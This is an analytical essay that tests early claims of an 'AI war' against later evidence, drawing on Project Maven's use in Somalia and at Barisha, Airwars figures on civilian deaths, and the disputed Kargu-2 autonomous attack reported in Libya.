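# How early claims of an AI revolution in war held up against later evidence

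## What a claim of an AI war asserts and how it can be checked

Armies use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data and then classifies, predicts or recommends, for jobs such as sorting drone video, proposing targets and steering drones over the last stretch of their flight. The United States began its AI targeting programme, Project Maven, in 2017, and Israel, Ukraine and Russia have since fielded systems of their own. Since 2021, officers, company executives and journalists have described at least five wars as the first AI war, or as the first in which AI was indispensable. Most of them spoke during the fighting or within weeks of its end, whereas inquiries, investigative reporting and research can take years to appear. Comparing the early claims with this later evidence requires settling what each speaker was claiming, because "AI war" can mean anything from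 a war in which the software worked to one that the software won.

### The wars given the label

In May 2021 the Israeli military called its operation in Gaza that month the first AI war, according to a Jerusalem Post report that War Defence News (2021) reprinted. In February 2024 TIME magazine applied the label to Ukraine, printing "The First AI War" on its cover for an article by Bergengruen (2024), *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data-analysis company Palantir, told Bergengruen that its software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine".

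In 2025 a former senior Israeli officer told The Jerusalem Post that the war Israel was then fighting was the world's first AI war. He counted Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran as fronts of one conflict that had begun in October 2023. The newspaper noted that the army had already used the phrase for its fighting in 2021. Another article in the paper described the Gaza war as one that "many claim" to be the first AI war, but quoted Doron Feldman, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, who thought AI was still far from revolutionising the battlefield.

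In July 2025 a lieutenant colonel, Gity (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Iran War Established a New Standard*, called the previous month's twelve-day war between Israel and Iran the first large-scale conflict in which AI was indispensable. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. On 27 March, Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reported a prediction by Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, that people would remember this war as the first large-scale combat operation that AI really drove. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) applied the label outright.

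Apart from those made by journalists, the claims came from the Israeli army, one of its former senior officers, a lieutenant colonel and two executives of Palantir, which supplied software for the wars they described. Their positions let them see more than most outsiders could, but also gave them a reason to judge what they saw favorably.

Some writers reject the description of the Iran war as the "first" AI war. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, place the 2026 strikes in a long history of attempts to shorten the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. *The Iran Case and Evolution of AI in Battlefield Operations*, from the Turkish think tank SETA, treats Iran as a more visible and more intensive version of what had already happened in Ukraine and Gaza. Both objections seem right, but a war that wasn't the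 first to involve AI can still be the one in which AI made a difference.

### Five levels of claim

In March 2026 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ cited a Washington Post report that US forces had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, and explained the number by saying that this was an AI-enabled war. This amounts to the claim that AI helped strike 1,000 targets, which could mean at least five things, each needing different evidence.

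| Level | What the speaker asserts | "AI helped strike 1,000 targets", read at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system works | The software can pick out real military targets |
| Use | Forces used it in the war | Officers relied on the software in preparing these strikes |
| Output | It produced more targets or strikes | Without the software, the day's total would have been lower |
| Effect | It changed the fighting | The extra strikes cost Iran some ability to fight |
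| Outcome | It changed who won or on what terms | The war ended differently because of those strikes |

The best evidence for a claim about capability is a test. Testers give the software images or records whose true content they know, in conditions close to those of the war, and count its hits, misses and false alarms. Savings in staff are weaker evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites work on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that grew out of Project Maven. With twenty people, the corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large saving in labour, but it does not measure how often the software is wrong.

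Checking whether a system was used requires records, or testimony from the people who ran it. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the campaign, reportedly used Maven extensively against Iran. In the war's first weeks, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how and to what extent Maven was used. The verb "helped" would be accurate here whether software had ranked all 1,000 targets or summarised a single intelligence report.

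To judge how much AI increased the number of strikes, one needs an estimate of what the same force would have struck on the same day without the software. RTÉ cited experts who put the first day at roughly twice the scale of the "Shock and Awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, a comparison that cannot isolate the effect of the software because the aircraft, bombs, enemy and intelligence had also changed. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates deliberate targeting, where planners have time to put a target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where a target turns up too late for that. An attacker who chooses when to start a war has time for deliberate targeting and can draw on a target bank, a stored list of places or people already judged fit to attack. The first day's total may then depend mostly on months of earlier planning and on the number of available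 aircraft. To credit AI, one would want to know how many of the 1,000 targets human staff would have missed or reached too late without it.

Gity offers a baseline for June 2025 in an article for The Jerusalem Post. He estimated that without AI, Israel would probably have got through no more than 5 to 10 per cent of its target list or would have had to fight a prolonged war of attrition. He gives no calculation for this estimate.

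The number of strikes is not evidence of their effect. Under Air Force doctrine, a target matters only to the extent that it enables something the enemy does that the commander needs to affect. Targeting that loses touch with the commander's objectives becomes "target servicing", the matching of available weapons to available targets. A claim about AI's effect in Iran would therefore need evidence that, for example, missile launches fell because of strikes that AI had made possible. A claim about the war's outcome would need all of that, a finished war, and some account of what else shaped the ending, including diplomacy and the economy.

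Speakers often move between these levels within one interview. The former Israeli officer said that 80 per cent of the army's strikes during the 2024 ground war in Lebanon were "AI-driven", which is a claim about use. He also said that the army found 400 new targets on some days, against 50 to 100 in all of 2009, which is a claim about output. An army can also raise that number by lowering its standard for what counts as a target, so the standard has to be reported with the count. His statement that at least 5,000 more Israeli soldiers would have died without these capabilities is a claim about effect, and the first two figures don't establish it.

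### What "AI" covers

The speakers in these five cases were also describing different systems. Ukraine's Avengers system uses image recognition to scan drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). A tester would check a sample of those flags to see how many were real targets and how many were repeat sightings of the same vehicle. Palantir's MetaConstellation does data fusion, combining satellite images, radar, intercepted messages and other feeds into one picture. A tester would check whether it joins records that belong together and whether commanders find things sooner with it.

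Lavender, an Israeli system, scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Its error rate depends on whether those people really belonged to one, which an outsider can rarely find out. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a more modest task, in which Claude, a language model (a program that reads and writes text) from the American company Anthropic, turned intelligence reports into plain language inside the Maven Smart System. Claude's accuracy at this task depends on whether the plain version is faithful to the report.

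Russia's Lancet drone is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until a target is found and then dives on it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says the Lancet recognizes targets autonomously in the final phase of flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, counts it among the first Russian weapons with machine vision, but says such drones were not fully AI-enabled in mid-2025 because they could not tell targets apart without a human. The two accounts are a year apart and the weapon may have improved in between, but much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as AI.

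*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers, developers and policymakers to avoid the term as far as they can and name the system instead. Its main argument is that a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. The same is true of praise. For example, a good record at spotting tanks is no evidence that a score attached to a person is reliable. The claim that "the army used AI" is true if the army used any one of these systems, so almost no evidence could refute it. The boundary between AI and ordinary software is also vague. Wood and colleagues date decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend options to decision-makers, to the 1970s.

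### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for US joint targeting, breaks an attack on a target of opportunity into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This means finding a possible target, identifying it, tracking it, approving an attack, carrying it out and checking the result.

Satellites, drones, radar and intercepts produce far more material than people can review. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, quoted by Chatham House, said more than 50,000 video streams came from the front each month. Image recognition helps find targets by marking the frames that people should check.

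In the *identify* step, analysts establish what the object is and exactly where it is, and keep a moving target in view. An Italian note to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016) places positive identification in the "fix" step in dynamic targeting. Data fusion and the scoring of people belong to the identify step, and a mistake here passes into every later step.

To *approve* an attack, an officer with the authority to order it weighs the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the likely harm to civilians, and chooses a weapon. Lawyers advise the officer, and software can recommend the target, the weapon or both. Ynetnews reports that Habsora (the Gospel), the Israeli army's system for recommending targets, uses hundreds of predictive algorithms to process a mass of data that the army calls "the pool" and recommend tunnels, rockets and other infrastructure. Analysts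 review the recommendations, and senior officers approve them for the target bank. This happens before any attack, so a count of approved targets is different from a count of strikes.

In a strike, a pilot, a gun crew or a drone operator attacks. A drone may use AI for terminal guidance, in which software steers it over the last stretch to a target a person has picked. This helps when jamming cuts the operator's signal.

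In the assess step, analysts try to work out what the strike did, and commanders decide whether to attack again. Gity writes that AI also supported this step in June 2025.

Sankar described targeting as a "very bureaucratic" process, which suggests that the software saves the most time in reading, sorting and passing information between desks. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Whether bombs then fall sooner depends on the slowest remaining step. If that step is an approval or an aircraft's flight time, faster sorting mostly lengthens the queue. A commander can also shorten the approval, but that means less checking.

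### Battle damage assessment

Battle damage assessment is the attempt to establish what a strike hit and what difference it made. Analysts first assess physical damage (is there a hole in the roof?), then functional damage (can the command post still send orders?), then the effect on the wider system (can the air defence network still work without that post?). The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also want analysts to report unintended damage and judge whether the strike met the commander's objectives, according to a wiki article on *Battle damage assessment* that summarises their guidance.

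Physical damage to a target is easier to check than the effect on how the target functions. Air Force doctrine warns that people usually cannot observe a target's functioning directly, and that plausible conclusions about it can involve speculation. A satellite image of a wrecked building, for example, does not show whether the staff had moved out the week before the strike.

Evidence on these questions comes late for several reasons. Wood and colleagues note that armies classify much about their newest systems, or publicise only part of it, so outsiders must rely on educated guesses. In an air campaign, the attacker holds no ground and cannot send anyone to inspect the damage. The enemy could settle many of the questions but has strong reasons to hide what it lost and what still works. Armies do investigate their own strikes, particularly those that go wrong, but may not publish the findings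 for years, if ever. The attacker's own tally, however, is ready the same evening. In the first days of a war, the public therefore has figures on output but little evidence of effect.

### The rule for judging a claim

A fair check tests a claim at the level at which the speaker made it and uses sources independent of the speaker wherever they exist.

Karp's statement that Palantir's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine is a claim about use. Bergengruen also reports sceptics who thought that AI tools had little influence on a grinding war of attrition. They may well have been right, but their point is about effect, so Karp's statement could still be true. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, published in November 2024 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, addresses use more directly. It found that AI was in experimental deployment and overwhelmingly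 in supporting roles. Even this doesn't clearly refute Karp's statement, since analysing data for targeters could count as a supporting role.

Press coverage can make a company's figure look independently confirmed when a newspaper has only repeated it. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. A claim that nobody independent has checked remains open rather than disproved. Claims by critics of military AI need the same checking. Early reports held that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on the targets Lavender generated. Kahn and colleagues, citing later journalism, think this was probably incorrect, and attribute the way the system was used to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

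## Iraq, Syria and Somalia from 2017: AI targeting that was disclosed years later

US forces took Project Maven's software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia more than three years before the Israeli military called its May 2021 operation in Gaza the first AI war. The Pentagon announced part of this in December 2017, but presented the software as help for analysts who watch drone video. Its role in strikes was not public until 2026, when Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson published her book *Project Maven*.

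### How Project Maven began

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, founded the project with a memo in late April 2017. It had six members at first, according to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed it, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran it day to day. Cukor's group had won Work over with a demonstration. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared.

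Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem that involved a lot of data and where an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Drone video seemed to fit. Allen reports that a team of analysts working around the clock could review only a fraction of what one drone collected. Much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

To automate this, Maven's staff had people label more than 150,000 images, and a neural network learned from these to recognise people, vehicles and buildings from the air. In the field, the model processed the video frame by frame, drew a box around each object it recognised, and tracked it. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then calculated the object's coordinates and put it on a map, work that analysts had previously done by hand.

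In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss Cukor's wish for a white dot on a map that an operator could click to take the coordinate and attack it. Officials said at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. But *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, says that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects.

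### How well the early models worked

The first public figures, from a trial with a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed place in the Middle East, were encouraging. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time after a few days and about 80 per cent after just over a week. The team revised the software six times in that period. Allen called Maven "game-changing" and took its success as proof that existing AI was ready to revolutionise many national security missions.

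Manson's book gives a much worse picture. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, says that the models in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that in Afghanistan the next year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites the book's estimate that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent.

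Both sets of figures may be right. The 80 per cent came from one location, after a week of adjusting the model to it, and Shanahan said in 2017 that more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals made a difference. The accounts also don't define accuracy, which could mean the share of objects in view that the software named correctly or the share of its alerts that were right. These can differ a lot. Whatever the measure, good results after a week of tuning were weak grounds for predicting a revolution.

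The early software was of little use in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose the country partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers", and partly because someone on the project knew a commander. The team installed the models at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. Because the software assessed each frame separately, the boxes it drew around objects flickered on and off. It also flagged far too much. The analysts quickly stopped using it, and Kraus writes that the operators disconnected it.

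The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. Later, during a live raid, the software detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had spotted, and some sceptics began to change their minds. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to Kraus, and Manson wrote that the system remained "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

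### Google leaves and Palantir comes in

By the end of 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google was supplying some of the algorithms, and Cukor also wanted it to build what Manson calls a Google Earth for war, a map showing officers everything the sensors found. Many Google employees protested when they learned of the company's role in 2018, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Its algorithms stayed in service in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

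Cukor went to Palantir for the map, having helped bring its data software to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data, not just display it. Palantir spent about six months building the pilot of what became the Maven Smart System, in competition with other developers. Before then, most units had viewed Maven's detections in whatever program they already used for drone video. The new platform combined the detections with other intelligence on one screen, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. US forces later used it to pass targets to Ukraine and, with language models added, in the 2026 war against Iran.

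### The strike at Barisha

On 26 October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

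Helicopters fired on the vehicle, a van, and killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The friend they were driving home, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm. He told his story to the American radio network NPR, which found that photographs of shrapnel and the damaged van supported his account (Michigan Public, 2019). The military had earlier said that its forces "protected all of the non-combatants" that night.

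The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and said the men were combatants, although it found no weapons, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). NPR later obtained the confidential file. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, written by a staff member of the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 14-page review in the file that concluded the raid harmed no civilians. The Pentagon dismissed the allegations as "not credible", partly because photographs that NPR and Airwars had submitted lacked metadata showing when and where they were taken. Just Security found no earlier case in which the military had required such metadata. According to Truthout, further weaknesses in the file are that troops had fired warning shots only seconds before the helicopters opened fire and that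 the reviewers never interviewed Barakat.

After more NPR reporting, the Pentagon opened a new investigation, which Connecticut Public (2024) reported. Shabibi writes that it never released the results.

If Manson's account is correct, the software worked as its designers intended and found a vehicle that people had overlooked. It could not determine who was in the van or why they were on that road, and the whole dispute is about those questions. AI helped with the finding stage of the targeting cycle, and any mistake came when people identified the target and approved the attack. A more accurate detector would not have saved the two men, though they might have survived if the software had missed the van.

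The public knew about this strike within weeks and argued about it for more than six years without knowing that AI had played a part. Manson's book is still the only original source for that disclosure. *Point, click, destroy* also reports that Maven was used in the Baghdadi operation and in the 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, but it takes this from the book.

### The Airwars figures for Somalia

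On 18 November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, which The Intercept headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before December 2017, the date Manson gives for Maven's arrival there, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

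| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If the average strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. With numbers this small, that difference could easily arise by chance.

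Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence for the advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures. The headline suggests that AI raised the death toll, but Shabibi doesn't claim this. He names other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved it.

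### Why the figures cannot show what Maven caused

The largest problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The Nation adds that US Africa Command, which was responsible for the strikes, could now attack anyone it deemed a member of al-Shabaab, the Somali insurgent group, whether or not the person posed a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack, and more junior commanders could approve one.

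Strikes rose before Maven arrived. Amnesty International dated the surge to April 2017, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in a count archived by Airwars, recorded at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than three times the previous year's number. Civilians were also reportedly killed before the software arrived. Airwars lists two men reportedly killed by a strike on 16 October 2017, and The Intercept (2019) describes Amnesty's account of three more deaths on 12 November. Amnesty said the broader mandate created the conditions for that incident.

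Shabibi's earlier period therefore contains about sixteen months under the strict rules and eight under the loose ones, while his later period falls entirely under the loose ones. One would expect more strikes and deaths in the later period even without Maven. The analysts at Baledogle also seem to have gone without Maven for part of that period. They stopped using the software soon after they got it, and no published account gives the date they resumed.

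The strike counts are uncertain. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) took 329 likely US strikes from Airwars' database, and Africa Command had claimed 245 of them. An analysis on Hiiraan Online warns that such broad criteria help catch covert strikes but can attribute attacks by others to the United States. The military's own figures are not a reliable check either. Africa Command said that none of its 110 strikes since June 2017 had caused any civilian casualties, which Amnesty's findings contradicted. Looser rules may also lead it to count more dead civilians as combatants.

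This does not rule out a role for Maven. Its purpose was to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle, so it may have led to some of the additional strikes. If so, correcting for the number of strikes would remove part of the software's effect.

To separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need a record of each strike showing whether Maven was running on the video, whether the software or a person found the target first, which rules applied, who approved the attack, and whom it killed. They could then compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. They would need to match similar targets, since units might use the software mainly in difficult cases. Maven also reached different sites at different times, so a change in harm that followed its arrival from site to site would suggest that the software was responsible, while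 a change everywhere in the spring of 2017 would suggest that the rules were.

The records would have to include attacks that commanders called off. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who noticed a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. The analyst took 40 seconds to spot the shepherd, while Maven took less than one second when it was later tested on the same video. One test on one video is weak evidence, but AI could reduce harm this way without Airwars detecting it, because people saved by a cancelled strike do not appear in a database of strikes.

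### What the public could have known

The Pentagon did not keep Maven completely secret. Government Executive and Allen both described its use in combat zones in December 2017, and *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (CNAS, 2017) presented this as a first for the military. If "first AI war" means the first war in which AI was used, anyone who applied the label to a war in 2021 or later was contradicting published reports.

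The public did not know that the software was being used in Somalia or that it had contributed to a strike that, according to the survivor, killed civilians. In 2017 Allen had thought the stakes were relatively low while AI was only counting cars, and foresaw harder questions once it helped decide whom to attack. By October 2019 Maven had gone much of the way toward that second use. The early accounts had exaggerated how well the software worked, but they had also understated what the military would do with it.

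Secrecy explains much of the delay. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. The number of strikes it assisted is also classified. Bateman, who worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when Maven was new and received a briefing on it, said in March 2026 that he was still unsure exactly how the US military was using AI against Iran. A lack of reports that an army is using AI is therefore weak evidence that it isn't, and calling any use of AI in war the "first" is especially risky because earlier cases may still be secret.

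Claims about scale are less likely to be proven wrong. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that the United States was using Maven in combat on a larger scale than ever before, and nothing disclosed about Somalia or Barisha contradicts her.

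## Libya 2020: the reported first attack by an autonomous weapon

In 2021 news outlets reported that an autonomous weapon had carried out an attack in Libya in 2020, although nobody had established that the weapon had acted autonomously. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The weapon in the reports was the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge and is made by the Turkish state-owned company STM.

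### The passage in the UN report

In April 2019 forces under the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord. Turkey supported the government with frigates, air defences, drones, artillery and military advisers, and by early June 2020 Haftar's forces had been driven from the area around the capital. A panel of six experts investigated breaches of the UN arms embargo on Libya.

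The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) described the retreat while explaining how foreign weapons had changed the war. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which the panel called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

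The operator of such a drone normally watches its video and sends it commands by radio. Without this link, a drone can still attack by using terminal guidance to reach a target that a person picked before the link dropped, or by searching an area and choosing a target itself. The word "find" suggests the second, but the rest of the sentence fits both.

The passage is also vague about what happened. The Panel attributed the attacks to combat drones "or" autonomous weapons, so any given attack could have come from combat drones, which people fly from the ground. In the next paragraph, the Panel wrote that both kinds of weapon had continually harassed the retreating troops. But "programmed" describes how someone had set up the weapons, and the Panel did not describe any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. It reported no death from a Kargu-2 and gave no place or date for an attack.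 Many later accounts use the date March 2020, which is when the government announced its offensive. In its table of embargo violations, the Panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 transfer to 27 May 2020, although the drones may have arrived earlier.

The Panel did not give a source for the sentence about programming. A note to the whole section lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic. By contrast, the Panel had testimony from three crew members of the cargo ship *Bana*, photographs of the weapons on board and a fuel receipt from Tripoli. The Panel's job was to prove that weapons had entered Libya, and it could do that for the Kargu-2 without learning which mode it had been used in.

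It also listed the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, among the weapons that reached the government's side. The Harpy dates from the 1980s and dives by itself on air-defence radar signals. The Panel may also have meant such weapons when it wrote of "systems" that needed no data link, in which case the sentence would be weaker evidence about the Kargu-2 than readers assumed.

### From a possible attack to a reported killing

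The story spread at the end of May 2021. In *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), Axios first reported that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya. It added that, "if confirmed", this would probably be the first known use of such a weapon to kill, and that it was unclear whether anyone had died. On 1 June, NPR ran a headline about a first battlefield killing, but wrote in the story, carried by Connecticut Public (2021), that the incident "may or may not" have been one.

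A 2021 press release from George Mason University, *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction*, did much the same. It begins with a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers", but a few lines later it quotes the drone researcher Zak Kallenborn as saying, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people".

Some outlets also changed what the Panel had written. Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* reposted a CNET article that quoted the key sentence without the words "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", which removed the possibility that those vehicles had carried out the attack. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* presented "autonomous mode" as a quotation from the Panel, but the phrase does not appear in the paragraphs on the Kargu-2. DroneXL's *First person killed by Turkish killer drone* cited the UN for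 a killing that the Panel had not reported.

In a careful article in June 2021, James Vincent of The Verge pointed out that the Panel had not said outright that autonomous machines killed anyone. But the article, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross case study, wrongly says the Panel wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the Panel's report, those words refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems that Haftar's side was using.

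### What STM and Turkish officials said

STM advertised the autonomy that it later denied using. Its marketing, quoted by Vincent, described onboard machine-learning software that could respond to fixed or moving targets, including vehicles and people. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) reported STM's claim that up to 20 of the drones could work together. It added that in autonomous mode the drone could be programmed to attack without a data link. That wording is so close to the Panel's that the Panel may have been repeating a product description, though Al-Monitor could equally have taken the wording from the Panel.

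After the press reports, Turkish officials and STM denied that the drones had chosen targets. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that forces had used the Kargu-2 in Libya several times. They said it flew to the target area autonomously, and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. According to The EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button and can cancel at any time before the attack.

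İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also rejected the allegation but conceded that Turkey could field the capability. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that even navigation to the target was under human control, whereas the military sources had described it as autonomous. The two statements may be compatible if an operator supervised the flight.

These denials are weak evidence. Turkey and STM would probably have issued them whether or not they were true, since an admission would have added a scandal to the embargo violation. The advertising is weak evidence too, because STM had an interest in making the drone sound advanced. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes both points and concludes that the drones were probably not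 quite killer robots.

In July 2025 STM called a new version of the Kargu fully autonomous, but described a test in which it dived on its target "under operator control". In May 2026 the company announced the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargus during a Turkish military exercise (STM 2026). One operator controlled the launch, and the drones then detected, classified and attacked their targets with live warheads. The exercise is better evidence of capability than a brochure, but the account comes from the manufacturer and concerns software six years newer than any used in Libya.

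### What researchers concluded

Researchers disagreed about what the Panel's wording implied. Kallenborn told Vincent that the report heavily implied autonomous use. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could be used that way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the government's side had been firing howitzers and long-range missiles in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to a particular weapon. McDonald's reading fits the text better, since the Panel explicitly described how the weapons were programmed but did not describe any particular attack.

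Others doubted that the incident would have been a first. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by NPR, pointed out that armies had been using loitering munitions in combat for some time. If any weapon that attacks without human oversight qualifies, the Harpy and the landmine both came decades earlier. Kallenborn replied that the Harpy responds to radar signals, which a child walking down a street does not give off, whereas image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. On this view, the Libyan incident may have been the first in which a weapon used machine learning to select a human target.

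The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu thought the argument over the first death missed the more important questions. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asks whether the drone's software could have recognised soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, as some in a retreating force may be. The law of war forbids attacking them whether a person or a program chooses the target. Bode and Watts (2023), who study autonomy in weapons, also made a case that did not depend on a first killing. They argued that the loitering munitions used in Libya, Syria, Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh had already set bad precedents for human control.

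The question was still open in 2024. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) lists the Kargu-2 as deployed in Libya, but notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such weapons in combat without human oversight. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) still wrote that the UN report "alleges" the attack.

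He also explained why it is so hard to check whether a drone acted autonomously. Autonomy depends on software, and on some drones it may be just a setting. Investigators who recover a drone can look for flight logs, images and video. A drone that cannot receive commands must have operated by itself, and one without a chip suited to AI probably did not. These hardware tests would help little with the Kargu-2, which STM built to work both autonomously and under manual control. As he had told Vincent in 2021, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Logs, recorded orders or an operator's testimony could settle the question.

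None of these has become public. By contrast, after a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026, specialists examined the wreckage before Ukraine attributed the deaths to AI targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Some writers have meanwhile become more certain about the attack. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) calls it the first known case of killer robots hunting people and dates it to 27 March 2020, the day the offensive was announced. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) dates it to 2021 and lists it among the first "documented cases" of autonomous weapons choosing targets without direct human control. Both cite the UN report and add no new evidence.

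### Grading the claim

The story combined several claims, and they do not all deserve the same grade.

| Level | Claim about Libya | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The Kargu-2 could find and attack a target by itself | Plausible. STM advertised it and Demir said Turkey could field it, but no independent test of the 2020 version is public |
| Use | Forces used the Kargu-2 | Well supported, by the Panel and by Turkish military sources |
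| Use | It selected its own targets there | Unresolved |
| Output | Autonomy produced more strikes | No evidence. Nobody has published a count of Kargu-2 strikes, in either mode |
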